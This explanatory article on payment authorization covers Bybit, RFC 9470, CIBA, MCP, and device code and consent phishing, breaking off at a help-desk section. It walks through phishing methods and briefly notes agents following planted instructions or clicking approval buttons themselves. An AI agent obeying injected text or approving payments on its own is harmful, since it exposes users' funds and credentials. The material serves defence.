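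Chrome introduced Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard from the same body as WebAuthn, in 2021. The browser shows the payee, the amount and the payment method in its own window, and the passkey signs those details together with the challenge. An online shop can open the window for a passkey registered with the customer's bank, so the customer doesn't have to leave the shop's site. The bank then compares the signed details with the payment it received.

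This protects against a shop whose page shows one price and charges another. It helps less when an attacker controls the browser, because the attacker can then change what the window shows. It also works poorly for supplier payments, because the window identifies the payee by a name or a web address, and the site requesting the payment supplies the name. If an attacker replaces Keller Print's account number, the window can still show "Keller Print" and 4,800 euros. A bank that uses the window for transfers should also display the account number and include it in the challenge.

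*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) describes a protocol that shows the transaction again on a second device before the user approves it. In a formal model, the protocol stays secure if an attacker controls either device but not both, provided the user compares the details on the two devices. If the user approves without comparing them, an attacker who controls the first device can get an altered transaction approved. The protocol still resists an attacker who controls only the second device, even if that attacker also steals passwords or sets up phishing sites.

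Attackers have controlled both devices by infecting customers' computers and phones with the Eurograbber malware, which stole more than 36 million euros from about 30,000 people in 2012. Their banks had sent codes by text message, and the malware on the phones could intercept them.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, because three authorised people signed a transaction after seeing false details of it on their screens. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

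Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program released funds only after several people had signed the same transaction. Bybit's staff prepared transactions on the website of Safe, the wallet's developer, and signed them with hardware devices that kept the keys offline. The attack went as follows:

1. The attackers took over the computer of a Safe developer and used that access to change the code of Safe's website.
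2. The new code behaved normally for other customers and waited for a transaction from Bybit's wallet.
3. When Bybit prepared a routine transfer between two of its own wallets, the website displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to the signing devices.
4. The three people approved it. Their devices showed technical data that was hard to interpret, so they relied on the website.
5. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written, which let them empty it.

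The cryptography worked as designed, because the wallet carried out exactly the transaction the three people had signed. Scanning the signers' computers for malware might not have helped, since the false display came from the genuine website.

Requiring three signatures added little protection because all three people relied on the same site. The bookkeeper's company would have the same problem if she and the director both approved a new supplier account on the same compromised web page, because both would see the same false account number. The director should read the number in a separate app that gets it directly from the bank, and compare it with one the supplier has confirmed by phone.

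Bybit's signers could also have calculated the intended transaction's digest on a separate computer and compared it with the one on the signing device. The two would not have matched. This check works for a few large transfers a month, if staff follow the procedure every time, but few people would do it for seven supplier payments a week.

The theft gave new urgency to "clear signing", in which the signing device translates a transaction into words and amounts that a person can check. With "blind signing", the device shows only a digest or raw data. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, had already proposed a common format for these translations, ERC-7730, in 2024. A developer publishes a file that explains what each part of a transaction means, for instance that one number is an amount of a certain currency and another is the recipient. The wallet uses the file to show "Send 4,800 USDC to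 Keller Print" instead of a string of hexadecimal digits.

An attacker may then want to forge the file, because a false description can make a harmful transaction look harmless. Wallets therefore need a trusted source of reviewed files. They also need a safe response when no file exists, which is likely when the attackers wrote the program themselves. In Bybit's case, the device could still have warned that the transaction would give unknown code full control of the wallet. A fixed rule that blocked such transactions would have been even safer, because it wouldn't have depended on anyone reading the warning.

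### Whether people notice altered details

Even an accurate display helps only if people compare it with what they intended. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this with a simulated online bank. Participants acted as customers making payments. For each payment, the bank texted them the details and a code, and they had to enter the code on the website to confirm. In some payments, the researchers changed the destination account number, as malware on the computer would, and the text message showed the changed number.

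*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), a later paper by three of the researchers, reports the results again. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when half the digits of the account number had changed and 61% of the time when only one digit in eight had changed. iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error* gives the same success rates but describes the first attack as a change of five or more digits.

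An attacker can't usually choose an account number that differs from the real one by a single digit, so the 21% figure is probably closer to the success rate of an ordinary attack. It may still understate the risk at work, because participants made only a few payments, while a bookkeeper approves hundreds a year, nearly all of them correct. Alzomai and colleagues warn that repeated checking is tedious and can lead to apathy.

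European account numbers (IBANs) make the comparison longer but rule out the smallest change. An IBAN contains two check digits, calculated from the rest of the number, that expose any error in a single digit. An attacker who wants an account ending in 3001 instead of 3000 therefore needs different check digits as well:

```
Supplier:  DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00
Attacker:  DE62 3704 0044 0532 0130 01
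```

A bank would accept both numbers as correctly formed. They differ in the last four digits but not in the middle, so someone who checks only the middle would miss the difference.

Software can compare all 22 characters for the customer. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the customer photograph the payment details on the computer screen, so that the phone can read them and compare them with the bank's text message. In their test, 12 people took 60 photographs, and the phone read 49 of them correctly. The other 11 would have needed another attempt.

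*IntegriScreen* (2020) developed the idea further, with a phone app that monitors the computer screen while the user fills in a payment form. In a preliminary study, the computer simulated 56 attacks, such as changing a value while the participant was typing. Participants caught 51 (91%), although nobody had told them what kinds of attack to expect. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. The result isn't directly comparable with the 2008 experiment, because the tasks and attacks were different, but it does suggest that people respond better to a specific warning than to a long number they have to check themselves.

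The bookkeeper's bank can do much of this comparison without a camera because it has a record of which account received the last 14 payments to Keller Print. If the new payment goes to the same account, the approval screen can show that. If not, the bank should show the old and new numbers together, highlight the digits that differ and require the same approval as it would for a change to the supplier's record. The bank can also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. Under the Council's text, companies may opt out of this check when they submit payments through dedicated automated channels. A company whose agent uses such a channel should keep the check on, since a person may not see the account number until the approval screen appears.

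For payments above 500 euros, the approval screen should appear in the bank's app on the bookkeeper's phone, and the bank should fill it in from the stored record. Many hardware keys also work with phones, so she can approve there with the same key and PIN. Malware on her laptop can still change the payment before it reaches the bank, but it can't change what the phone shows her. She should compare the phone with the invoice or the confirmed supplier record rather than the laptop, which may be displaying the payment she expects.

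## Passing the demand for authentication through an API

When the bookkeeper pays through the bank's website, the bank can show her an approval screen. Her agent's orders arrive through the bank's API (application programming interface), which takes requests from other programs. The API receives the order for 4,800 euros but has no login page. The bank's login server has a login page, but it issued the agent's token before the order existed and never receives the order. The API therefore needs a way to reject the order and send the agent's software a response specifying what kind of login would make the order acceptable.

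In OAuth terms, the API is the resource server, the login server is the authorization server, and the program making the request, here the bookkeeper's agent, is the client.

### The six steps of RFC 9470

The step-up protocol by Bertocci and Campbell, also known as RFC 9470, works like this:

1. The client sends its request with the access token it already has.
2. The API finds that the login behind the token is too weak or too old. It refuses the request and describes the login it needs.
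3. The client opens the login server's page in the user's browser and passes on those requirements.
4. The user authenticates, and the login server issues a new token that records when and how she did so.
5. The client repeats the request with the new token.
6. The API checks the new record and carries out the request.

The refusal in step 2 could look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
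  error_description="Log in again to send this payment",
  acr_values="https://bank.example/key-and-pin",
  max_age="300"
```

The error means that the token may be valid but the login behind it doesn't meet the API's requirements. `acr_values` lists the kinds of login the API will accept, in order of preference. `max_age` is the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt. The matching fields in the token are `acr`, which gives the kind of login, and `auth_time`, which gives its time.

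### A ten-minute-old login

Suppose the bookkeeper logged in at 10:00 to connect her agent, and the agent sends the payment at 10:10. Tokens store times as seconds since the start of 1970, so the API can subtract one from the other:

```
now        1796638200   (7 December 2026, 10:10:00 UTC)
auth_time  1796637600   (7 December 2026, 10:00:00 UTC)
age               600   more than 300, so the API refuses
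```

The agent may try to solve the problem by using its refresh token to get a new access token:

| Time | What happens | `auth_time` | Age of login | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 10:10:00 | The agent sends the payment | 10:00:00 | 600 s | Refused |
| 10:10:05 | The agent renews its token and tries again | 10:00:00 | 605 s | Refused |
| 10:11:20 | The agent tries again, after the bookkeeper has authenticated at 10:11:00 | 10:11:00 | 20 s | Accepted |

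Renewing an access token doesn't satisfy a demand for recent authentication, because it shows only that the agent still holds the refresh token. The IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires `auth_time` to stay the same in every token that comes from one login. WorkOS, which sells login services, reports in *RFC 9470 explained* (2026) that the login library Better Auth mistakenly restarted its freshness period at every renewal, so sessions stayed "fresh" indefinitely until version 1.6 fixed it.

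A 300-second limit can also let the agent get a new token without the bookkeeper doing anything. If she had logged in through the same browser at 10:08 to read a statement, the login server wouldn't have to prompt her at 10:11, because that login would be only three minutes old. For large payments, the API should therefore request `max_age=0`, which forces a new login, and accept only an `auth_time` later than when it refused the request. Each login should count only once, as with other proofs for large payments.

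### Checking that the login server complied

`max_age` is more binding than `acr_values`. Under the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the login standard both come from, a login server must try to authenticate the user again if her last login is older than `max_age`, but trying to meet `acr_values` is optional. If the server can't meet them, it can still return a valid token describing the user's existing login. Bertocci and Campbell recommend returning an error instead, so that the client doesn't keep collecting tokens the API will refuse, but not every login server does this. The bank and its login server also have to agree on what each `acr` value means, because the standard doesn't define the values.

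The demand also passes through the user's browser, and anyone who controls the browser can delete it. Visma's *Re-Authentication and Step-Up Authentication*, a guide for developers who use its login service, warns about this and tells them to check the returned fields. The API should also check every token and refuse any that lacks `acr` or `auth_time`.

Bertocci and Campbell describe two risks in the refusal. A malicious API could use it to send people login prompts. And if an API requires a hardware key from some users but not others, an attacker can use the difference to choose targets.

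### What RFC 9470 leaves out

RFC 9470 has no rule for deciding which requests are risky, so the bank has to supply one, for instance a fixed list of operations and a threshold of 500 euros.

It also doesn't connect the login to the operation. Neither the refusal nor the new token has to contain a payee or an amount, and the bookkeeper may see only an ordinary login page. After she logs in, the agent could send 4,800 euros to a different account, and the new token would pass the same check.

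### Putting the payment into the token

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a field for the missing details. An ordinary OAuth permission, called a scope, is a short name such as `payments:send`. The new field, `authorization_details`, can describe a single payment:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "4800.00"},
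  "creditorName": "Keller Print",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE89370400440532013000"}
}]
```

The agent sends this to the login server, which shows the bookkeeper the payment and asks her to approve it. The server then gives the API the approved details, usually by writing them into the new token, and the API pays only if the order matches them. The login server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, which makes it harder to slip in a detail that the approval screen wouldn't show.

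These details also pass through the browser by default. The client can protect them by signing the request, or by sending it straight to the login server and giving the browser only a reference to it.

The bank still has to limit how many times an approval can be used. In an example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the token lasts 3,600 seconds. If the API checks only that the payment details match the approval, the agent could pay Keller Print 4,800 euros repeatedly for an hour.

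RFC 9396 also has no standard way for an API to reply to a request by listing the details that must be approved first, so the agent's developer has to learn each bank's format in advance. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an error message for such replies and a way to publish the formats. Zehavi works at Raiffeisen Bank International, and the proposal was still a draft in June.

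### Sending the request to the person's phone

RFC 9470 relies on a browser with the user in front of it. An agent that runs on a server at night has neither. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, known as CIBA, specify a decoupled approval, meaning one that the person gives on a different device from the one that made the request:

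1. The client's backend sends a request directly to the login server. It proves its own identity and includes one hint about who the user is, such as her email address or account number.
2. The login server replies at once with a random request number and an expiry time.
3. The login server contacts the bookkeeper's phone, where she authenticates and approves or refuses.
4. The client collects the result. It can keep asking the login server (poll), wait for a notice that the result is ready (ping), or have the login server deliver the result (push).
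5. If she approved, the result includes an access token, which the client sends to the API with the payment.

A polling client waits five seconds between polls unless the login server sets another interval. In one example by Fernandez and colleagues, the authentication request expires after 120 seconds. That suits a customer at a shop counter, but a request sent at three in the morning would expire while the bookkeeper slept. Her agent should ask for a longer expiry or hold the payment until she starts work.

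The client can add a binding message, a short text such as "W4SCT" that appears both on the phone and on the device where the request began. If the two match, the user knows which request she is approving. This works at a shop terminal but does little for an agent working alone, because the bookkeeper isn't looking at another screen. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, instead requires a readable statement of purpose in this field. This is easier to understand than a code, but the client's backend writes it. The API doesn't check the payment against the statement, so the message could name the printer while the agent pays somebody else.

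CIBA requests can also carry `authorization_details`, so the phone can show the amount and account number that the API will enforce. This prevents the requesting backend from showing one account and paying another. But the backend still supplies the details, so if the agent took the account number from a forged invoice, the phone will show the forger's account. The bank therefore still needs to compare the number with earlier payments.

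This process produces a token from the login server rather than the bookkeeper's signature, so a dispute would again depend on the bank's own records. CIBA lets the login server choose how to authenticate her, so the bank's app can supply the missing signature by having her passkey sign the canonical digest of the payment.

Anyone who can start CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) requests can send unexpected prompts to a user's phone and hope the user approves one. The optional defence is a user code, a secret the user gives the client each time before the login server will contact the phone. The client must not store the code, so an unattended agent can't use this defence.

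### More permission is not a fresh login

The bookkeeper's agent may reach the accounting service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a client, the agent's software, calls tools on a server. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. It has a "Step-Up Authorization Flow", but that flow deals with permissions. If the agent may only draft payments and tries to send one, the server replies:

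```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:send"
```

Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client then combines the scopes it has already requested with the one it lacks, asks the login server for a token that covers them all, and repeats the call. The client should limit its retries.

The two refusals look alike but have different effects:

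| | Missing permission | Login too old or too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 403, `insufficient_scope` | 401, `insufficient_user_authentication` |
| What the client requests | More scopes | A new login |
| What the new token changes | The agent can do more | The API has newer evidence about the person |
| Defined in MCP | Yes | No |

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that MCP's authorization rules don't mention RFC 9470, `max_age` or `auth_time`. An agent that already has `payments:send` can therefore keep using it for weeks, and the server has no standard MCP message for requiring the bookkeeper to log in again. If the server used the missing-scope error, the agent would get wider permissions, perhaps still without a fresh login. The server could send the RFC 9470 error anyway, but MCP clients have no instructions for handling it, and some would probably treat it as an expired token and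 just renew the token.

WorkOS interprets the rules correctly, though it sells a product for this problem. The draft of the next Model Context Protocol version, as posted on the protocol's site at the end of October, still covered only scopes.

### Why MCP sends secrets to a web page

Through elicitation, MCP lets a server pause a tool call and ask the user for something. In form mode, the agent's software shows a form and passes the answers back. In URL mode, the server provides a web address for the user to open. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) bars forms from requesting passwords, access tokens or payment credentials, and requires URL mode for them.

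Whatever the bookkeeper types into a form passes through the agent's software. It may end up in a log or in the text that the language model reads, where an attacker could plant an instruction to send it elsewhere. An agent could also fill in a form without her. With URL mode, she types into the server's own page. The agent's software must show her the full address, get her consent, and then open the page so that neither the software nor the model can see its content.

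When someone opens the link, the server must check that the person logged in on the page is the person whose agent made the call. Otherwise an attacker could have their own agent request a bank connection from the accounting service, then send the resulting link to the bookkeeper. If she completed the login, the service would attach her bank access to the attacker's account.

An "accept" response from the agent means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server must check separately whether the user finished authenticating. Descope, another login vendor, notes that since July a server may prompt the user only while handling a request from the client, and concludes that every prompt traces back to something the user started. This conclusion is too optimistic for an unattended agent, because a planted instruction may have started the request.

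WorkOS recommends using URL mode to add the missing approval step. For the 4,800-euro payment, it could work as follows:

1. The agent calls the payment tool. The server stores the order and returns a link to its approval page.
2. The page checks that the visitor is the bookkeeper, sends her to the login server for a fresh login, and shows her the stored order.
3. She approves, and the server records the approval with a short expiry.
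4. The agent repeats the call. The server compares it with the stored order and carries it out once.

The agent's own token stays the same throughout. MCP forbids servers to use URL mode in place of their normal authorization. WorkOS concedes that the rules don't specify whether a server may use it to have an already authorized user confirm an operation. This is probably allowed, since MCP lists payments among the uses of URL mode.

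Agents that control a browser on the bookkeeper's computer might open the page and press the approve button themselves. The login on that page should therefore require her PIN and a touch on her hardware key.

### Which products support these methods

Support for `max_age` is fairly common, and Auth0 and WorkOS both document it. Auth0 prefers it to a plain request for a new login because the response must include `auth_time`. Visma also accepts it but warns that a value of 0 ends the user's whole session. Authlete, which sells software for building login servers, documents the whole RFC 9470 exchange.

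`acr_values` is less dependable. According to WorkOS in August 2026, Okta accepts only a fixed set of values, FusionAuth had left a request for the feature open for years, and Keycloak has had a bug that made it choose the weakest of several listed levels. WorkOS also cites an open report that ZITADEL accepted `max_age` and then let the user bypass it. All four compete with WorkOS, so a buyer should test the current version of each.

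Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* describes CIBA support in the PingOne service. Ubisecure's *OpenID Connect CIBA authentication method Developer Guide* lists support with some limitations, and itsme, a Belgian identity app, offers a version of CIBA to its partner companies.

A login server can publish its features in a metadata file, where a developer can look for three entries:

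| Feature | Entry in the metadata |
|---|---|
| RFC 9470 | `acr_values_supported` |
| Rich Authorization Requests | `authorization_details_types_supported` |
| CIBA | `urn:openid:params:grant-type:ciba` in `grant_types_supported` |

A server without the first entry may still support `max_age`, which is older than RFC 9470.

The agent's software must also be able to handle the demand for authentication. Vercel, a web hosting company, says that the choice between form and URL mode depends on what each client can handle. In February, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the only way to grant a missing permission was to log out and connect again. If the bookkeeper's agent can't open approval links, the accounting service can send a CIBA request to her phone instead, or refuse the payment and leave it as a draft for her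 to send herself.

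## Device code phishing and consent phishing

People who approve requests on their phones can't see which computer or program sent them. Attackers exploit this by getting victims to log in for them on the genuine login page, without needing a stolen password. In device code phishing, the attacker starts a login and persuades someone else to finish it. In consent phishing, the attacker persuades someone to give a malicious application access to their account.

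### Logging in on a device without a keyboard

Typing a password with a television remote is slow, and many printers have no browser. Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, also known as RFC 8628, moved the login to a second device:

1. The television asks the login server for a pair of codes.
2. The server returns a long device code, which the television keeps to itself, a short user code such as WDJB-MJHT, and the address of a login page.
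3. The television displays the user code and the address.
4. The person opens the page on a phone or laptop, logs in, enters the user code and approves the request.
5. Meanwhile, the television sends its device code to the server every five seconds to ask whether the person has finished. After the approval, the server replies with an access token and often a refresh token.

The server gives the tokens to whoever holds the device code. That is normally a device in the same room as the user, such as a television, but the server doesn't check where the device is.

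### Why a passkey doesn't help

An attacker's program can take the television's place and request a pair of codes from the company's login server. It can pose as a well-known application because, as Denniss and colleagues warn, software on such devices generally can't keep a secret that would prove its identity. The attacker emails the bookkeeper a payment notice that seems to come from Keller Print and tells her to enter the user code on the login page to open it. She checks the address, logs in with her hardware key and PIN, enters the code and approves the request. The attacker's program then sends its device code to the server and collects the tokens.

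The victim's passkey worked correctly, but it protects her only from fake sites, and she was on the real one. The server applied her login to the attacker's request because the code she entered identified that request. She may not even have needed the passkey, since Microsoft reports that victims who were already logged in only had to enter the code and confirm. Huntress' *What is Device Code Phishing?* points out that enabling passkeys doesn't turn off device code logins, so a company can't fix this just by introducing them.

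The attacker's token can also satisfy an API that requires a recent, strong login. If the login server copies the details of the bookkeeper's login into the token, `acr` and `auth_time` will correctly show a login with a key and PIN a few seconds ago. An API with a 300-second limit would accept that token for the next five minutes. A bank that requires her signature on each large payment is better protected, because the attacker would still have to get her to approve the payment itself.

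### The Storm-2372 campaign

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks that began in August 2024. The attackers contacted targets on WhatsApp, Signal or Microsoft Teams, posing as prominent people they would want to meet. After building some trust, the attackers emailed an invitation to an online meeting. The meeting ID in the invitation was a user code, which the victim entered on Microsoft's real login page.

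The targets included governments, non-governmental organisations, and companies in defence, telecommunications, health and energy. They were in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. Microsoft didn't publish the number of victims. The attackers searched stolen mailboxes for words such as "password", "admin" and "ministry", and copied the emails they found. They also sent new invitations from victims' accounts to colleagues, who had more reason to trust them.

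In February 2025, the group began requesting codes in the name of Microsoft Authentication Broker, a component that handles logins for other applications. The resulting refresh token let the attackers register their own computer with the victim's organisation. They could then use that computer to obtain a Primary Refresh Token, a credential that opens many of the organisation's services. Registering a computer therefore needs an extra check, as does changing a password or authenticator. Microsoft suggests limiting who can register computers.

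Microsoft at first had moderate confidence that the group served Russian interests. In July 2026 it identified the group as part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

### The campaigns of 2026

Criminals can now rent the tools for device code phishing. One service, EvilTokens, cost $1,500 up front and $500 a month (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). The service appeared in February 2026, and within seven months its customers had broken into more than 12,000 inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations.

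Heaton (2026), in *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger in your*, reports that the targets included builders, wholesalers, property companies and financial firms. An AI assistant read each stolen mailbox and worked out who approved payments and where a false invoice was most likely to succeed. An attacker with the bookkeeper's mailbox could learn how Keller Print words its invoices, then send her a convincing request to change the account number.

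Microsoft took EvilTokens offline in September under a court order, and London police arrested two men. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* describes a campaign that began on 2 March and targeted 344 organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany. Its figures may overlap with those for EvilTokens, because Microsoft links that service to a campaign on the same hosting platform. The security company Arctic Wolf tracked another large campaign from early April, run through a service called Kali365.

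The attacks continued after the takedown. In November, one operation registered 468 of its own devices to 326 Microsoft 365 accounts at 305 organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Payment Lures Trick Microsoft 365 Users Into Typing the Attacker’s Code* (2026) describes emails that attackers sent that month with "payment advice" attachments, which led to a fake document page displaying a code. Bookkeepers receive genuine emails like these all the time, so telling them to distrust anything about payments would be impractical.

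### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application under a harmless name, such as "Invoice Viewer", and sends the bookkeeper a link to connect it. The link opens the real login page. After she logs in, the page lists the permissions the application requests, such as reading her email and keeping that access while she is away. If she accepts, the login server issues tokens to the attacker's application.

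She went through the same process to connect her own agent, so the page looks familiar. A passkey doesn't help here either, because she is again on the real site and her login is genuine.

The application never receives her password and doesn't need it. Login servers usually store an application's permissions separately from the password, and some leave its refresh token valid when the password changes. The attacker may therefore still be reading her email weeks after she has chosen a new password. To end the access, she or an administrator has to remove the application's permissions and revoke its tokens.

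### The Salesforce thefts

In 2025, attackers stole data from companies that keep their customer records in Salesforce. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in June that the attackers phoned employees, pretending to be IT support, and guided them to Salesforce's page for connecting applications. The employees entered a code the caller gave them and approved the connection. The application was often a modified version of Data Loader, a tool for importing and exporting Salesforce records in bulk, and the attackers used it to copy the companies' data. Some victims received extortion demands months later.

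Google attributed the calls to a group it tracks as UNC6040. The attackers deceived employees rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. Google later disclosed that one of its own Salesforce systems, which held contact details for small and medium-sized businesses, was also affected.

These thefts combined device code phishing with consent phishing. The code linked an employee's login to the attackers' software, and the approval gave that software continuing access to the data. Phoning the victim also let the attackers answer doubts and supply a new code if the first expired.

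### Why the approver can't tell who is asking

In August 2026, the IETF, which develops internet standards, published *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, guidance by Kasselman, Fett and Skokan on logins and approvals that involve two devices. It traces the attacks to the lack of an authenticated connection between the device that makes a request and the device that approves it. The person approving has to decide whether the request is genuine, usually without reliable evidence of where it came from. The guidance calls attacks on such approvals "cross-device consent phishing", which includes device code phishing. It doesn't cover malicious applications like "Invoice Viewer", but those exploit a similar gap, because the permission page may show an application's name without showing who controls it.

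In one example, customers unlock rental bicycles by scanning a QR code. A thief copies the code from one bicycle and sticks the copy on another at the far end of the rack. When a customer scans the copy and pays, the first bicycle unlocks and the thief rides away on it. The customer used the real service and authorized a real payment, but had no way to tell that the code belonged to another bicycle.

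In another example, a caller claims to work for the customer's bank and asks her to review some suspicious payments. The caller triggers several requests, which she correctly declines. The caller then says the bank must move her money to a new account for safety, and she approves the next request. Dynamic linking wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because she might believe the caller and approve even if her phone showed the correct amount and account number.

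Risk scores can also miss these attacks. If a service examines only the approving device, the login looks normal because the bookkeeper is using her usual laptop at her usual time. Denniss and colleagues note that information about this device may reveal little about the one requesting access. A service should therefore assess both devices and compare them, though some attackers prepare for this. The Storm-2372 group used internet connections in its targets' regions, and the March campaign used a hosting service whose addresses had a good reputation.

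### Blocking device codes and approving applications

Microsoft recommends blocking device code logins wherever possible. *Revisiting sound guidance* (Walton, 2026) calls this the most effective defence and advises limiting exceptions to specific approved devices. The bookkeeper never needs device codes for her work, so her company can block them for her account. If a meeting-room screen needs them, the company can allow them for that screen only.

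Before blocking device code login, administrators must find out which devices and tools depend on it. The block applies only to the company's login server, so other services, such as a bank or Salesforce, need their own settings. An attacker who takes over an approved device can still use it to start a device code login.

Requiring an administrator to approve new applications protects against consent phishing. When the bookkeeper tries to connect "Invoice Viewer", the administrator can check who publishes it and whether it needs to read her email. But an administrator can also be deceived, and may approve the application for the whole company. The rule may not remove applications that staff connected earlier, so someone should review those separately.

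Requiring approval for applications also does little against device code phishing, because the attacker can use the name of an application the company already trusts. The Storm-2372 group used a Microsoft application. A company therefore needs both controls.

### Showing where a request came from

Denniss and colleagues foresaw device code phishing in 2019. They recommended that login servers show people that they are authorizing a device, display information about it and prompt them to confirm that they have it with them. Kasselman and colleagues add that the page should show who started the request, why, and what will happen if the person agrees. Declining should be the default or be at least as prominent as approving.

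The page can't reliably supply all of this information, because the requesting software can give a false name and a proxy can make the software's location look plausible. Since 2021, Microsoft has asked people to confirm that they are logging in to the application they expect, but the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 still succeeded. If the victim expects to open a Microsoft document, a Microsoft application's name on the screen looks right.

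A server can also ask people to check that the code on the login page matches the one on their device. This catches some mistakes, but in a phishing attack the victim sees matching codes because the attacker's page displays the code. Asking for a second code has a similar weakness, since a caller can persuade the victim to read it aloud.

Training helps people recognise unusual requests, but Kasselman and colleagues think it isn't enough on its own, because a careful attack can look almost identical to a legitimate login.

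### Short-lived codes

Microsoft's device codes expire after 15 minutes. In older attacks, the attacker put the code in the email, so a victim who opened the message 20 minutes later couldn't use it. In April 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that avoided this problem by requesting the code only when the victim clicked the link:

| Time | Code sent in the email | Code requested after the click |
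|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The attacker requests a code and sends the email | The attacker sends the email |
| 9:15 | The code expires | No code exists yet |
| 11:40 | The victim clicks, but the code no longer works | The victim clicks and gets a new code |
| 11:42 | The login fails | The login succeeds |

The attacker's page often also copied the code to the victim's clipboard, so entering it took only a few seconds. Cutting the code's time limit from 15 minutes to two would make legitimate logins harder and probably wouldn't stop many of these attacks.

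Making each code valid only once prevents an attacker from sending the same one to a thousand people, but not from requesting a new code for each victim. Limiting the number of requests slows mass campaigns but has little effect on an attack against one company.

### Checking that the devices are close together

The IETF's guidance recommends including a proximity check where possible. If the requesting device has to be near the approving phone, an attacker abroad can't use a code that the bookkeeper enters in her office. The method matters because some checks are easy to get around:

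| Check | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | The server compares the two devices' network addresses | A VPN can imitate a shared network, and a phone using mobile data may fail although it is nearby |
| Same location | The server compares satellite positions or locations estimated from network addresses | An attacker can fake a position, and address-based estimates can be wrong |
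| Cable | The person connects the devices physically | The devices need matching ports, and some companies block them |
| Bluetooth | One device must receive a radio signal from the other | Both need suitable hardware and software |

FIDO cross-device login, which lets people log in on a laptop with a phone's passkey, requires the phone to be within Bluetooth range of the laptop. After scanning the laptop's QR code, the phone broadcasts an encrypted Bluetooth message containing information the laptop needs to connect to it. Both devices then connect through an internet service, and the phone signs the login. If an attacker in another country emails a victim a QR code from the attacker's laptop, the login fails because that laptop is too far away to receive the phone's message.

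Kasselman and colleagues recommend FIDO cross-device login whenever the devices support it. Their second choice is CIBA, which sends a request to the person's phone, preferably with a proximity check and limits on who can start a request. They recommend device codes only if neither alternative works and the service adds other protections. They also advise against using device codes to access sensitive or valuable resources.

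A proximity check doesn't establish that the person meant to approve the request. The two bicycles in the rack could both be within Bluetooth range of the customer's phone, and malware on a nearby computer could use that computer's Bluetooth to pass the check. The check also doesn't help against an application like "Invoice Viewer", because the bookkeeper can log in and approve it on a single computer.

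### Removing an attacker's access

A password reset alone isn't enough after either kind of phishing. The company has to find and remove each form of access the attacker obtained:

| What the attacker has | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| A refresh token | Revoke the user's sessions and refresh tokens |
| An access token | Disable the account until the token expires |
| A registered device | Delete the device |
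| A malicious application | Remove its permissions and revoke its tokens |
| A rule that forwards or hides email | Delete the rule |

Microsoft warns that access tokens can keep working for up to an hour after an administrator revokes the user's sessions. It therefore recommends temporarily disabling the account, even though this locks the user out. The delay matters because in some cases the attackers registered a device within ten minutes of breaking in.

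### When an agent asks for approval by phone

The usual advice is to decline any request you didn't start. A bookkeeper whose agent asks for approval by phone can't follow that advice, because the agent starts the requests, often while she is doing something else. If an attacker can send a similar request, its arrival won't seem unusual to her.

A proximity check can't help if the agent runs in a data centre. The bank should therefore accept approval requests only from agents the customer has already connected, and require each agent to prove its identity with its own private key. Her phone should show the name she gave the agent when she connected it, rather than a name supplied with the request. Then an attacker who knows only her email address can't send her a request. The key doesn't protect her if her own agent follows a planted instruction, so she still has to check the payment.

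If each approval covers only one payment, a bookkeeper who mistakenly approves 4,800 euros can lose the company at most that amount. But if she mistakenly grants an attacker's program general access to the bank, it could keep making small payments or collecting information long after she has put down the phone.

Connecting a new agent therefore needs more protection than approving one payment. She should start the connection herself from the bank's website with an ordinary browser login, never by entering a code someone has sent or read to her. The bank should require her hardware key and PIN, show exactly what the agent will be able to do, and notify the director. If someone phones about a pending request, she should hang up and open the bank's app herself. The caller may have created any request she finds there, so she should approve it only if it matches an invoice or task she already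 knows about.

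## Account recovery and the help desk

An attacker who can't deceive the bookkeeper can try to deceive the support staff who can replace her authenticator. If a support agent will register a new security key for any caller who knows her manager's name, her hardware key and PIN protect the account no better than that name does. The bank will accept the new key at every check, including the one before payments, so the caller doesn't need to steal the old one.

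Account recovery is how someone who has lost their authenticators gets back into an account. Many companies leave it to a help desk, whose staff reset passwords and register new devices over the phone. These companies often pay an outside contractor to run the help desk.

### How the callers prepare

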